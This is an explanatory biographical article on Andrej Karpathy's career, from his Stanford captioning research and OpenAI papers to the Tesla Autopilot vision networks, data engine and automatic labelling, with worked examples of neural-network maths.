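# Andrej Karpathy's career: OpenAI, Tesla Autopilot, Eureka Labs and Anthropic

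## Who is Andrej Karpathy, and what did he do before Tesla?

Andrej Karpathy (born 23 October 1986) is a Slovak-Canadian AI researcher and teacher. He was a founding member of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and then ran the computer vision team behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. After leaving Tesla, he returned to OpenAI for a year, founded an education company called Eureka Labs, and joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Many people outside the field know him for his free video lectures on how AI works, or for coining "vibe coding", which means building software by prompting an AI without reading the code it writes.

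| Dates | Organisation | Work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 – June 2017 | OpenAI | Research scientist and founding member |
| June 2017 – July 2022 | Tesla | Director of AI; led Autopilot's computer vision team |
| February 2023 – February 2024 | OpenAI | Built a new team working on the training of language models |
| July 2024 – May 2026 | Eureka Labs | Founder |
| May 2026 – present (December 2026) | Anthropic | Research on pretraining |

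### Neural networks, training and language models

All of these jobs involve neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. The input is also a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The first layer multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear step to each sum, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, using its own weights. The last layer produces the answer, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The non-linear steps matter because the layers would otherwise reduce to a single multiplication. A network that has these steps and enough weights can approximate a very wide range of relations between input and output.

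Training is the search for good weights. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. The training program runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error with a formula (the loss), and calculates whether raising each weight would increase or decrease the error. It then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next examples.

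Suppose a network has one weight, *w* = 2, and multiplies its input by that weight. If the input is 3 and the right answer is 9, the network outputs 6, and the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so raising *w* lowers the error. Raising *w* by 0.18, one hundredth of the slope's size, brings the output to 6.54 and the squared error down to about 6.05. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and backpropagation finds the slopes for all of them in one pass, working from the output back to the input. Years later Karpathy wrote micrograd, a tiny program that does backpropagation one number at a time, so that learners could see the whole mechanism.

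A large language model (LLM) is a neural network for text. Its input is a stretch of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token in position *i* and $x_{<i}$ is every token before it. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in making an LLM. The training program goes through a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Nobody has to label the text, since the next token is the right answer. A pretrained model can continue a text plausibly, and further stages of training teach it to converse, answer questions and write programs.

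### From Bratislava to Stanford

Karpathy spent his childhood in Bratislava, now the capital of Slovakia, and moved with his family to Toronto at 15. He found his first audience as a teacher on YouTube, where he began posting videos in 2006 under the name badmephisto. His tutorials on solving the Rubik's Cube at speed became popular, and Feliks Zemdegs, later a world record holder, has said he learned from them.

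According to the timeline on his website, Karpathy studied at the University of Toronto from 2005 to 2009, with a double major in computer science and physics. There he attended the class and reading groups of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, when most of the field had little interest in them. He then did a master's degree at the University of British Columbia, where he worked on software that controls the movements of animated figures in a physics simulation. In 2011 he started a PhD at Stanford under Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that researchers used to test their vision systems.

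He also interned at Google three times. In 2011 he worked on learning from unlabeled videos at the young Google Brain group, and in 2013 he worked on classifying YouTube videos at large scale at Google Research. In 2015 he joined the reinforcement learning team at DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought the year before. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making the actions that earn rewards more likely.

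While still a student, he designed Stanford's first course on deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) and was its primary instructor. Enrollment in the course, CS231n (Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition), grew from 150 students in 2015 to 330 in 2016 and 750 in 2017, making it one of the largest classes at the university. The notes were free online, and people far from Stanford also learned from them.

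### Captions, and a contest with a machine

Karpathy's doctoral research combined two types of neural network that researchers had developed separately. A convolutional network processes images by sliding small grids of weights across them, so it can detect a pattern it has learned anywhere in the picture. A recurrent network processes sequences. It reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

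Karpathy and Li's *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, which appeared in 2015 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, used both types to write captions for photographs. The training data were photographs with several sentences that people had written about each. Nothing in the data showed which words went with which part of a picture, so the first half of the method worked that out. A detector picked 19 promising regions of the photograph, and a convolutional network turned each region, and the picture as a whole, into a vector (a list of numbers). A recurrent network that read the sentence in both directions turned each word into a vector of the same length. For every word, the method found the region whose vector matched it best, and the sum of these best matches was the score for the picture and the sentence together:

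$$S = \sum_t \max_i \; v_i^{\top} s_t$$

where $v_i$ is the vector for region *i* and $s_t$ the vector for word *t*. Training raised the scores of true pairs above the scores of mismatched ones. In the course of this, words such as "dog" came to match the regions that had dogs in them.

The second half wrote new sentences. Another recurrent network received the image's vector at its first step, then predicted one word at a time, based on the image and the words so far, until it predicted an end marker. Its captions did better than those made by reusing the sentence of the most similar picture in the training set. The system was limited because the network received the image only once, as a single vector, and the two halves needed separate training. A Google team under Oriol Vinyals presented a similar captioning system at the same conference.

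The captioning model already predicted the next word, as an LLM does, but it started from a photograph. In 2015 Karpathy released char-rnn, a program that uses only text and trains a recurrent network to predict it one character at a time. Trained on Shakespeare's plays, the network produced passable imitations of a play's layout and spelling. When the training data was the Linux source code, it produced text that looked like code, with most brackets in place, but didn't work. These networks were language models as defined above, but they were small and predated the transformer, the 2017 network design that made much larger models worthwhile.

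Karpathy became a minor legend among students by competing against GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry in the 2014 ImageNet challenge. Programs in the annual challenge had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. A program could make five guesses per picture, and it made an error if none was right. GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.7% on the full test set of 100,000 images. Nobody had a good figure for people, so Karpathy built a labelling tool that displayed sample pictures of every category, practised on 500 images, and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) reports error rates of 5.1% for Karpathy and 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same 1,500 pictures, or about 77 mistakes against 102.

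Karpathy lost points on fine distinctions between breeds and on categories he had forgotten were on the list, while GoogLeNet had trouble with small or thin objects and colour-filtered photographs. Karpathy's 5.1% error rate is the score of one expert after long practice, so it doesn't establish "human performance" on ImageNet, though people often cite it that way. A second person, who trained on fewer pictures, labelled 258 images and got 12.0% of them wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's rate on that sample. In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, below Karpathy's. Karpathy notes on his site that people still jokingly call him the "reference human" for ImageNet.

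### OpenAI, 2015 to 2017

OpenAI announced its launch on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges, and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. Karpathy was still a PhD candidate. In *Inside OpenAI*, a Future of Life Institute interview from that month, he said the project began with Greg Brockman, who had left his job as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and was asking people in the field about starting a research-focused AI venture.

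News reports often call Karpathy a "co-founder" of OpenAI, but "founding member", the term on his own website, is more exact. OpenAI (2015), the launch announcement, named Ilya Sutskever as research director, Brockman as chief technology officer, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. It listed Karpathy third among seven researchers and engineers described as "the group's other founding members". "Co-founder" is understandable, since he was there on the first day and the announcement gives nobody that title. But it suggests he helped set up and govern the organisation, and the announcement puts him among the research staff. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) counts Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever as the co-founders and calls Karpathy an OpenAI scientist.

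An older Stanford page of Karpathy's says he worked on computer vision, generative modelling and reinforcement learning at OpenAI. Two papers from 2017 are examples of the generative modelling and reinforcement learning work.

In *PixelCNN++*, Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) improved PixelCNN, a generative model of images that researchers at DeepMind had introduced the year before. A generative model produces new examples of the kind it was trained on. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. PixelCNN puts these values in order from the top left to the bottom right and, like a language model, predicts each from those before it. The formula is the one given above for text, with colour values in place of tokens. To make a picture, the program picks the first pixel's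 values at random according to the predicted probabilities, feeds them back into the model, and repeats this for each remaining pixel.

The original PixelCNN gave a separate probability to each of the 256 possible values, as if they were 256 unrelated words. At the start of training, therefore, nothing in the model reflected the fact that a brightness of 128 is close to 127 and 129. It had to learn this from examples, and a value that never occurred in the training data would end up with a probability of zero. PixelCNN++ assumes instead that behind each whole number lies a continuous intensity, which gets rounded. The intensity follows a mix of a few bell-shaped curves (logistic distributions), each with a centre $\mu$, a width $s$ and a share $\pi$ of the total. The probability of the whole number *x* is the area under the curves between *x* − 0.5 and *x* + 0.5:

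$$P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i \left[ \sigma\!\left(\frac{x+0.5-\mu_i}{s_i}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{x-0.5-\mu_i}{s_i}\right) \right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Take a single curve with its centre at 128 and a width of 2. The value 128 then has a probability of about 12.4%, its neighbour 129 about 11.7%, and the distant value 140 about 0.1%. Closeness is part of the formula and needs no learning. At the two ends of the scale the formula counts the whole tail of the curve, so pure black and pure white get extra probability, which suits real photographs, where 255 is far more common than 254. About five curves were enough. The network thus had far fewer numbers to output for each pixel, and in the team's experiments it learned much faster, above all early in training.

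The other changes were to the network itself. The original handled red, green and blue in separate groups of features throughout. Salimans and colleagues instead gave the network whole pixels from above and to the left, and separated the colours only at the end. The network predicts red first, then shifts its prediction for green according to the red, and its prediction for blue according to both. They also shrank the image in the middle of the network, which cuts the computation by a factor of four at each step and helps the model capture large shapes. Shrinking loses detail, so they added short-cut connections that carry it from the early layers to the late ones. To stop the model from memorising its training pictures, they used dropout, a standard technique that switches off a random part of the network at each training step.

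PixelCNN++ set a new record on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs, with a score of 2.92 bits per colour value. The score measures how much probability a model gives to the actual colour values in pictures it was not trained on, and lower is better. Guessing blindly among the 256 possible values would score 8 bits. The previous best model, PixelRNN, had scored 3.00, the original PixelCNN 3.14, and an improved version of PixelCNN 3.03. The improvement of 0.08 bits over PixelRNN comes to about 246 bits per picture, since each picture has 3,072 colour values.

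The team removed the changes one by one to see which mattered. The network failed to train at all without the short-cuts. The score worsened to 3.11 when they added noise to the pixels instead of using the rounding formula. Training was slower with 256 separate probabilities, but the team did not claim that the new formula would also have improved the original PixelCNN, because the two networks differed in other ways.

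The team also built a reduced model that could see only a 15-by-8-pixel patch next to the pixel it was predicting. It scored 3.03, the same as the improved PixelCNN, but its pictures had no overall structure, only plausible texture that never formed an object. Most of the score evidently comes from guessing a pixel from its near neighbours, so a model can score well while capturing little of what a picture shows.

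Karpathy was second author, after Tianlin Shi, on *World of Bits*, a reinforcement learning paper they and colleagues presented at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in 2017. Most reinforcement learning research then used video games, which conveniently keep score but have little to do with what people want done. *World of Bits* proposed using the web instead. An agent (a program that acts towards a goal) would receive an instruction, the image on the screen and the text on the page, and respond as a person does, by moving the mouse, clicking and typing.

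Experiments on the web are hard to repeat because pages change from day to day, and websites don't indicate whether a visitor has completed a task. The team first wrote its own pages, with about a hundred small tasks such as pressing a particular button, picking a date or filling in a short form. Each task ran in a window of 160 by 210 pixels, and the page computed the reward automatically. For real websites, the team recorded the traffic between browser and site while people worked through a task, then played the recording back to the agent as a frozen copy of the site. Some of these tasks used flight-booking forms. For others, paid online workers wrote questions that a given site could answer and demonstrated how to find the answers.

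The network first learned to imitate people's recorded clicks and keystrokes. Then, in reinforcement learning, the agent tried tasks itself, and the training strengthened whatever led to reward. The agents learned to complete a range of the tasks, but people did much better, especially on tasks with many steps. In hindsight, one handicap was that the networks began with random weights and had to learn what a button is, and what the word "submit" means, from the tasks alone. The agents that now operate computers start from a pretrained LLM, which already has most of that knowledge. Researchers went on using the miniature tasks for years as a benchmark called MiniWoB.

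### The move to Tesla

On 20 June 2017 news broke that Karpathy was leaving for Tesla. Teslarati's *Tesla’s newest Autopilot Vision head* reported a company statement naming him Director of AI and Autopilot Vision. The article presented him as the replacement for Chris Lattner, the departing head of Autopilot software, and said he would report directly to Musk and work closely with Jim Keller, who ran Autopilot's hardware.

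When Musk hired Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, for Tesla, he was both Tesla's chief executive and a member of OpenAI's board, where he stayed until 2018. On 13 June, a week before news of the hire, he replied to an email about how to get OpenAI enough computing power at the lowest cost, according to a timeline OpenAI has published. Fortune (2022) wrote that Musk had "poached" Karpathy.

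Musk's hiring of Karpathy from OpenAI came up in court nine years later. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed the non-profit's mission for profit, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, cited the hire to argue that Musk's own loyalties had been divided. According to Bloomberg, Savitt also showed the jury an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with their pitching jobs to people at OpenAI.

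Musk testified that he did not ask Karpathy to leave OpenAI and hired him only after hearing that he was already leaving, according to The Verge's trial log, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The Verge's *It’s a free country* reports that when Savitt asked whether a board member should have urged Karpathy to stay, Musk answered that people should have the right to work where they want.

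Brockman gave a different account, testifying that Musk had asked OpenAI for help with self-driving and that he and three colleagues, including Karpathy, had worked at Tesla over several months. "It was pretty clear this was not something we could say no to," he said, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Brockman said Musk later came to him with "an apology and a confession," saying that Karpathy had accepted his offer to run Autopilot.

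Both men had a stake in the verdict, so the documents from 2017 deserve more weight than either man's memory. In one email Musk wrote that he had just talked to Andrej, who had accepted a post as a director at Tesla. Electrek's *Musk’s AI empire is unraveling* (2026) quotes Musk telling a Tesla vice president, "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me," and that the hire "had to be done". The article is openly hostile to Musk and misdates the hire to late 2017, but it is quoting an exhibit in the case. Musk expected his colleagues at OpenAI to be angry and thought the hire worth it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he merely gave a job to someone already leaving.

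The quoted testimony does not quite show that Brockman directly contradicted Musk, although Electrek says he did. Musk could have made an offer, and felt he owed an apology for it, even if Karpathy had already told him he meant to leave. The evidence does establish that Musk made the offer while he was a director of OpenAI, apparently after Karpathy had spent months on loan to Tesla. That is enough to justify "poached" in the ordinary sense. Whether Karpathy would have left anyway is a separate question, and his website gives only the dates of the move, not the reason.

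KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury found for Altman and OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the jury did not settle the point.

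## How did his team at Tesla teach cars to see?

Karpathy led the team that built Autopilot's vision system, which uses camera images to identify what is around the car. According to his website, the team did all of Tesla's in-house data labelling, trained the neural networks and deployed them on Tesla's own chip. Labelling means marking the right answers in training data, such as the position of every car in a picture. A separate group under Pete Bannon designed the chip, which runs the networks inside the car.

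When Karpathy arrived in 2017, Autopilot mostly kept a car in its lane on the highway and at a safe distance from the car in front. He later explained his team's work in three public talks: Tesla's Autonomy Day in April 2019, a workshop at the CVPR conference in June 2021, and Tesla's AI Day in August 2021. The last two describe the system as it was about a year before he left.

### Software 2.0

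In November 2017, five months after joining Tesla, Karpathy published an essay called "Software 2.0". His term for ordinary code, in which a programmer writes every instruction, is Software 1.0. In Software 2.0 the program consists of a neural network's weights, and nobody writes those by hand. The programmer chooses the design of the network and collects examples of correct behaviour, and training finds the weights:

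$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the network with weights *w*, $x_i$ is an example such as a photograph, $y_i$ is its label, and *L* is the loss. The programmer changes what the program does by changing the examples.

*Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)*, Full Stack Deep Learning's notes on a lecture he gave, explains why this is practical. Nobody could search through all possible programs, and changing one character of ordinary code usually breaks it. But weights vary smoothly, so backpropagation can find small changes that improve the result.

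One of Tesla's tasks was to predict when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Karpathy's team collected recordings of cars that cut in and cars that didn't, and trained a network to tell them apart. They did this instead of writing rules by hand, such as checking for a flashing indicator and measuring sideways movement.

In the essay, Karpathy also predicted that many future programmers would spend their time collecting, cleaning and labelling data instead of maintaining complicated code. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) highlighted this prediction. At Tesla, people still had to write code for that work. The lecture notes list tools for displaying the data, editing labels, finding probable mistakes and settling disagreements between labellers.

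In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy recalled that Autopilot once had a lot of conventional code, written in C++, alongside some networks for recognising images. As the networks grew, they took over more of the work, and the team deleted the code they replaced. He gave the example of the code that combined information from different cameras and moments.

Some programmers were sceptical of the essay. Boykis (2017) argued that the best way to understand software is to read the source code, and a network with millions of weights has nothing comparable to read. Karpathy had warned in the essay that such programs can fail silently, for example by absorbing biases in their training data. Boykis also pointed out that Karpathy made his students program the training procedure from scratch, so his way of working still required learning to program.

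The objection that neural networks are hard to understand matters a great deal in a car. When a network fails to detect a stop sign, engineers can't look for a faulty line as they would in ordinary code. Karpathy's team had to find failures by running the network on real roads, and correct them with more data.

### One network with many outputs

Eight cameras around a Tesla each delivered images of 1,280 by 960 pixels about 36 times a second, for a total of roughly 350 million pixels a second. The system had to turn these into a three-dimensional description of everything relevant to driving, which Tesla called the "vector space". It included the positions of lane lines, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, and the position, direction and speed of every other vehicle. The car's screen displayed part of this description.

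In *Tesla AI Day 2021*, a transcript of the August event, Karpathy describes how the design developed, starting with the networks of about 2017, which processed one image at a time. The first part of each network, a convolutional network called the backbone, turned the image into several grids of numbers called features. The fine grids held detail from small patches, and the coarse ones held information about the whole scene. Further layers combined them. For example, a small blob is hard to identify from its own pixels, but it is probably a car if the coarse grid shows that it lies where the highway meets the horizon.

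The last part, called a head, turned the features into an answer. The head for detecting cars laid a grid over the image and predicted whether there was a car at each position. Where it detected one, it also predicted the car's size, type and other properties.

The team soon needed its software to recognise traffic lights, lane lines, kerbs and much else. They gave each task its own head on a shared backbone and named the design HydraNet, after the many-headed monster. The main gain was speed. If the backbone needs ten units of computation and each head needs one, fifty separate networks would need 550 units, while a HydraNet with fifty heads would need 60.

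The design also made it easier to divide the work. An engineer could retrain the traffic-light head without affecting the lane-line head, so the team didn't have to test every task again. They often saved the backbone's features to disk and trained only the heads on them, which took less computation than running the backbone each time. Occasionally they retrained everything together. By 2021 the heads branched further into "trunks" and "terminals", according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), a report on the CVPR talk. Karpathy said in the talk that about 20 people were working full time on training this single network.

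### From eight images to one map

HydraNet's weakness became obvious when Tesla began work on Smart Summon, a feature that lets a parked car drive across a car park to its owner. The car needed the kerbs' positions on the ground, but the network only marked them in each camera's image. The team wrote a C++ program, the occupancy tracker, to project these marks onto the ground and join them up across cameras and over time. The team found its many settings extremely hard to tune by hand.

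The larger problem, which better tuning would not have solved, was that a kerb could look right in the image and still end up in the wrong place on the ground. To place it correctly, the program needed to know the distance to every pixel very accurately. For example, if a camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and each pixel covers 0.04 degrees, an error of one pixel moves a kerb 10 metres away by about 5 centimetres, but one 50 metres away by about 1.3 metres. Slopes in the road make the problem worse. Large vehicles also caused trouble, because one could stretch across five of the eight cameras without any of them capturing all of it.

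The team therefore built a network that takes in all eight images together and directly produces a map of the surroundings as seen from above. It was difficult to decide which parts of which images should determine each point on the map. Tesla knows where the cameras are, so geometry gives a rough answer, but a fixed rule cannot allow for obstructions. If a lorry blocks the view of a kerb, the pixels at the calculated position show the lorry, and the useful evidence may be elsewhere in the image.

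A transformer can, because it calculates afresh for each scene how much weight to give to each piece of its input. In Tesla's version every point *i* on the map has a vector called a query, which encodes its position and the kind of evidence relevant to it. Every patch *j* of every image has a key, a vector that encodes what the patch shows and where, and a value, a vector with the information it can supply. The network compares the query with all the keys and takes a weighted average of the values. Leaving out a scaling constant, the formula is:

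$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^{\top} k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^{\top} k_m)}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ the key, $v_j$ the value and $a_{ij}$ the share of patch *j* in the result $z_i$. Suppose there are three patches, and their keys match a query with scores of 4, 1 and 0. The first patch then supplies about 94% of the information and the second about 5%. If a lorry covers the first patch, that patch's key changes. If the new key scores 0, the first patch's share falls to 21% and the second's rises to 58%. The network learns how to form the queries, keys and values during training, so engineers don't have to write a rule for when a lorry blocks the view.

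No two Teslas have their cameras pointing in exactly the same directions, which was another source of error. The team added a step that uses each car's measurements to adjust its images to match the view of a standard, imaginary camera. Karpathy said this improved the results quite a bit.

At AI Day, Karpathy called the difference between the old and new maps "night and day". He showed side-by-side videos in which the new kerb lines were clean enough to drive by, but he didn't support the claim with error rates. The change is still a good example of Software 2.0, because a trained network took over a job that the team had tried and failed to do well in C++.

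### Remembering what is out of sight

The new network still treated each moment separately. A single set of images doesn't show whether another car is moving or whether a pedestrian is behind a van. So the team added a queue that stored recent features along with the car's own speed and acceleration, and another part of the network that combined them.

The queue saved features about every 27 milliseconds, or roughly once per frame, so the network could still use its earlier views of a car that had gone behind another. But during a long wait at a red light, older features would drop out of the queue, including those of a road marking 50 metres back that might show the car was in a turning lane. The team added a second queue that saved features each time the car travelled a certain distance. Nothing new entered that queue while the car stood still, so the features of the marking stayed in it.

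The team tried several designs for combining the stored features. Karpathy spent the most time on a recurrent network that kept its running summary as a grid over the ground. It updated only the squares that were near the car and visible to its cameras. If a lorry hid part of a junction, the network could keep its earlier information about that part until the view cleared.

In one of Karpathy's videos, a car passed in front of two others. The older network lost the hidden cars and then misplaced them when they were half visible. The new network kept track of them throughout. It also estimated speed much better because it could use changes over time. Its estimates almost matched the radar's, which mattered because Tesla was then removing radar from its cars.

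None of this relied on a detailed map made in advance. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop* quotes him as saying that a Tesla coming to an intersection has to work out where the lanes are and which traffic lights apply to them, as if seeing the intersection for the first time.

### The data engine

These networks had hundreds of millions of weights, and Karpathy said at AI Day that a good design only sets an upper limit on performance. Reaching that limit takes data. At Autonomy Day he showed a network drawing straight lane lines on a curving residential street. It had learned from random images, mostly of straight highways. The team had no way to tell the network that the white lines mattered and the trees didn't, so they could only add labelled pictures of curving streets until it picked up the pattern.

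The team called its method for doing this the data engine. It was a loop of finding failures, collecting similar cases from customers' cars, labelling them, retraining the network and sending it out again. Stop signs partly hidden by leaves are a good example, which *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an article from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, describes. Together with the general procedure from Autonomy Day, the steps were these:

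1. Engineers notice that the network misses some hidden stop signs, and keep those images as a test for later versions.
2. They train a rough detector for hidden stop signs on the few examples they already have.
3. They send the detector to customers' cars, which upload images whenever it reports a match. In this case the cars returned tens of thousands.
4. Labellers mark the real stop signs and reject the false alarms.
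5. The team adds the images to the training data, retrains the network, and checks it against the saved failures.
6. Tesla sends the improved network to the cars, and the search for failures starts again.

The rough detector doesn't need to be very accurate. If one image in 10,000 has a hidden stop sign, labellers would find about 100 in a million random images. With a detector that is right only one time in five, they would find 10,000 in 50,000 uploads. The cars only collect data, and all the learning takes place in Tesla's data centres.

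The labels could also define the right answer. When Karpathy joined, the network detected a car with a bicycle on its rack as two objects. That was accurate but unhelpful to the software that plans a route, since the bicycle moves with the car. The team gathered more pictures like this from the fleet and labelled each car and its bicycle as a single car, and the network learned to do the same.

### Shadow mode and triggers

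Tesla could test a new network on the road before letting it affect the driving. In shadow mode, the network runs in customers' cars and makes predictions but doesn't control the vehicle. Software then compares the predictions with what happens.

*post Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, a transcript of the event, shows how this worked for cars cutting in. Tesla had its fleet send recordings whenever a car moved from a neighbouring lane into the Tesla's lane. Software went back through each recording and labelled the earlier images with what happened next, such as the car cutting in 1.3 seconds later. This method could label about half a million images without human labellers.

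The team trained a network on these examples and ran it in shadow mode. In one clip, the network predicted that a car drifting towards the lane line would cut in, but the car stayed in its lane. The team added false alarms like this one, along with cut-ins the network had missed, to the training data, again with automatic labels. After a few rounds, the team was satisfied with the balance between the two kinds of error and let the network influence the driving, about three months before Autonomy Day.

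In *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*, Shapiro describes a stricter process, in which a network goes through the recorded scenes until it makes no mistakes. Shapiro works for Nvidia, which supplied the training computers. Karpathy's own account of the cut-in network is more believable, because he allowed for some errors and described the release as a matter of judgment.

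A trigger is a rule that makes a car save and send a recording. By June 2021 Tesla had 221 of them, all written by hand, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. The team took four months to develop them. Some triggers detected contradictions, for example between two cameras or between a camera and the radar. Others detected difficult scenes, such as the entrance to a tunnel or a car with objects on its roof.

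Someone at CVPR asked whether software could invent the triggers. Karpathy thought this would be very tricky, because a general trigger wouldn't capture the particular ways the network fails. A person has to realise, for example, that tunnels might be a problem. So people still had to write the triggers, even though the team had replaced some hand-written driving rules.

Triggers only partly address Boykis's objection. They catch a silent failure if it causes a disagreement, makes the driver intervene, or occurs in a type of scene that someone thought to list. Other failures can go unnoticed until they cause a problem.

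### Labels from people, and from hindsight

Most of Tesla's labels came from an outside company when Karpathy started. He found the company slow and the quality "not amazing", so Tesla hired its own labellers. By August 2021 it had more than 1,000, who worked closely with the engineers.

At first, Tesla's labelers drew outlines on individual images. But the new network produced a three-dimensional map, so it needed three-dimensional labels to learn from. Tesla built tools that reconstructed the scene from a video and let people label it there. Full Stack Economics' *Tesla is finally getting serious about self-driving* explains that such tools multiply a worker's output because a person labels an object once in the shared 3D space, and software can then locate it in the overlapping camera images. One label covers all 216 images of a kerb that is in view of three cameras for two seconds.

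Even this was too slow for the millions of examples the networks needed. Karpathy thought that people are good at recognising what things are and computers are better at measuring where they are, so the two should share the work.

Tesla was already getting labels from drivers and instruments in 2019. When a driver turned left at an intersection, the car recorded its steering angle and position, which showed a good path through the intersection. The team trained a network to predict such paths. They also used radar to label how far away other cars were, so that a network could learn to judge distance from images alone.

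By 2021 Tesla had a much larger system for automatic labelling. It ran large neural networks in the data centre on video clips of 45 seconds to a minute, together with data on the car's movement. These networks could be far too slow to use in a car, because the labelling did not have to happen in real time. They could also use later frames to label earlier ones. If a pedestrian goes behind a van and comes out two seconds later and three metres further on, the software can fill in a walking speed of 1.5 metres a second for the time they were hidden. These labels train the car's own network, which has to estimate the same speed without the later frames.

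To label the road surface, the software trained a small network that takes a point on the ground and gives its height and type, such as kerb or lane line. The software projected these points into all eight camera images and adjusted the network until they matched what the images showed. It could also combine recordings from several cars, in one example using 16 trips through the same place to cover parts of the road that no single car had seen well. Tesla needed the result only to label the recordings, so it didn't have to keep a map up to date.

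In one recording, a truck dropped snow in front of the cameras and the network lost track of the car ahead. Tesla collected similar clips from the fleet, and the system labelled 10,000 of them within a week, which would have taken people several months.

Automatic labels can be wrong, and a network that learns from them may pick up the errors. Tesla reduced this risk by checking the labels against radar and having people review and correct them. TechTalks noted that Karpathy didn't say how much correction was necessary, so it is hard to tell how automatic the system was.

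The team kept improving the system after AI Day. Electrek (2021) reported in December that Karpathy had posted images from new networks that assign every part of a scene to an object or a type of surface. The networks were "too raw to run in the car", he wrote, but their results fed into the automatic labelling.

### The scale in 2021

Karpathy and his colleagues gave two sets of figures that summer, all about the project to drive without radar except the numbers for staff and computers.

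| | CVPR, June 2021 | AI Day, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Video clips | 1 million, ten seconds each | 2.5 million |
| Labels | 6 billion | more than 10 billion |
| Data volume | 1.5 petabytes | not given |
| Triggers or conditions | 221 triggers | about 200 conditions |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) for training | 5,760 in one cluster | just under 10,000 in total |
| Human labellers | not given | more than 1,000 |

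The June data came from seven rounds of shadow mode. The August figures are larger, perhaps because they include data the team generated but left out of the finished dataset, though the speakers did not explain the difference. Six billion labels in a million clips is 6,000 per clip, or about 17 objects at any moment on average.

Each "clip" probably includes recordings from several cameras. At 1.5 petabytes, a million clips would average 1.5 gigabytes each, but ten seconds of video from one camera come to only about 0.66 gigabytes, even without compression. AIwire's *With ‘Dojo’ in the Future, Tesla Reveals Its Massive Precursor Supercomputer* (2021) reports that the million videos came from each of the eight cameras.

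The cluster that Karpathy presented in June had 720 computers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each. (TechTalks gives 80 computers, evidently by mistake, since its GPU total is right.) Karpathy believed it was roughly the fifth most powerful supercomputer in the world. AIwire estimated its speed at 81.6 petaflops, or 81.6 million billion calculations a second, based on how similar machines had done on Linpack, the test behind the Top500 ranking. The fifth machine in that ranking reached 63.5 petaflops, so Karpathy's claim is consistent with the published list, though the list often leaves out companies' private machines. Nvidia's figure of 1.8 exaflops, or 1,800 petaflops, is for the less precise arithmetic that suits neural networks.

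### What Karpathy's colleagues did

Karpathy was the public face of this work, but by 2021 other people led large parts of it. *post Tesla AI day 2021*, a transcript with headings for each speaker, shows how the work was divided. Karpathy introduced himself as the leader of the vision team and presented the networks and the human labelling. Ashok Elluswamy presented planning, automatic labelling and simulation, and led the teams working on them. Milan Kovac was responsible for getting the networks to run in the car and for most of the computing systems that trained and tested them. Ganesh Venkataramanan presented Dojo, a training computer that Tesla was designing around its own chips.

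Karpathy's website lists labelling, training and deployment as his team's work, which is a fair outline of his remit but doesn't show who did what. He explained the automatic labelling system at CVPR, but it was not his work alone. Kovac's group wrote the software that fitted the networks onto Tesla's chip, and ran more than a million tests a week on over 3,000 of Tesla's in-car computers.

Elluswamy's simulator produced artificial road scenes, which came with perfect labels because the software had placed every object. At Autonomy Day, Karpathy had argued that simulation was no substitute for real data, since real roads contain things nobody would think to simulate. By 2021, Tesla was using simulation for scenes that were rare or hard to label, such as people running on a highway or a crowd crossing a street. It had already trained the networks in its cars on 300 million simulated images.

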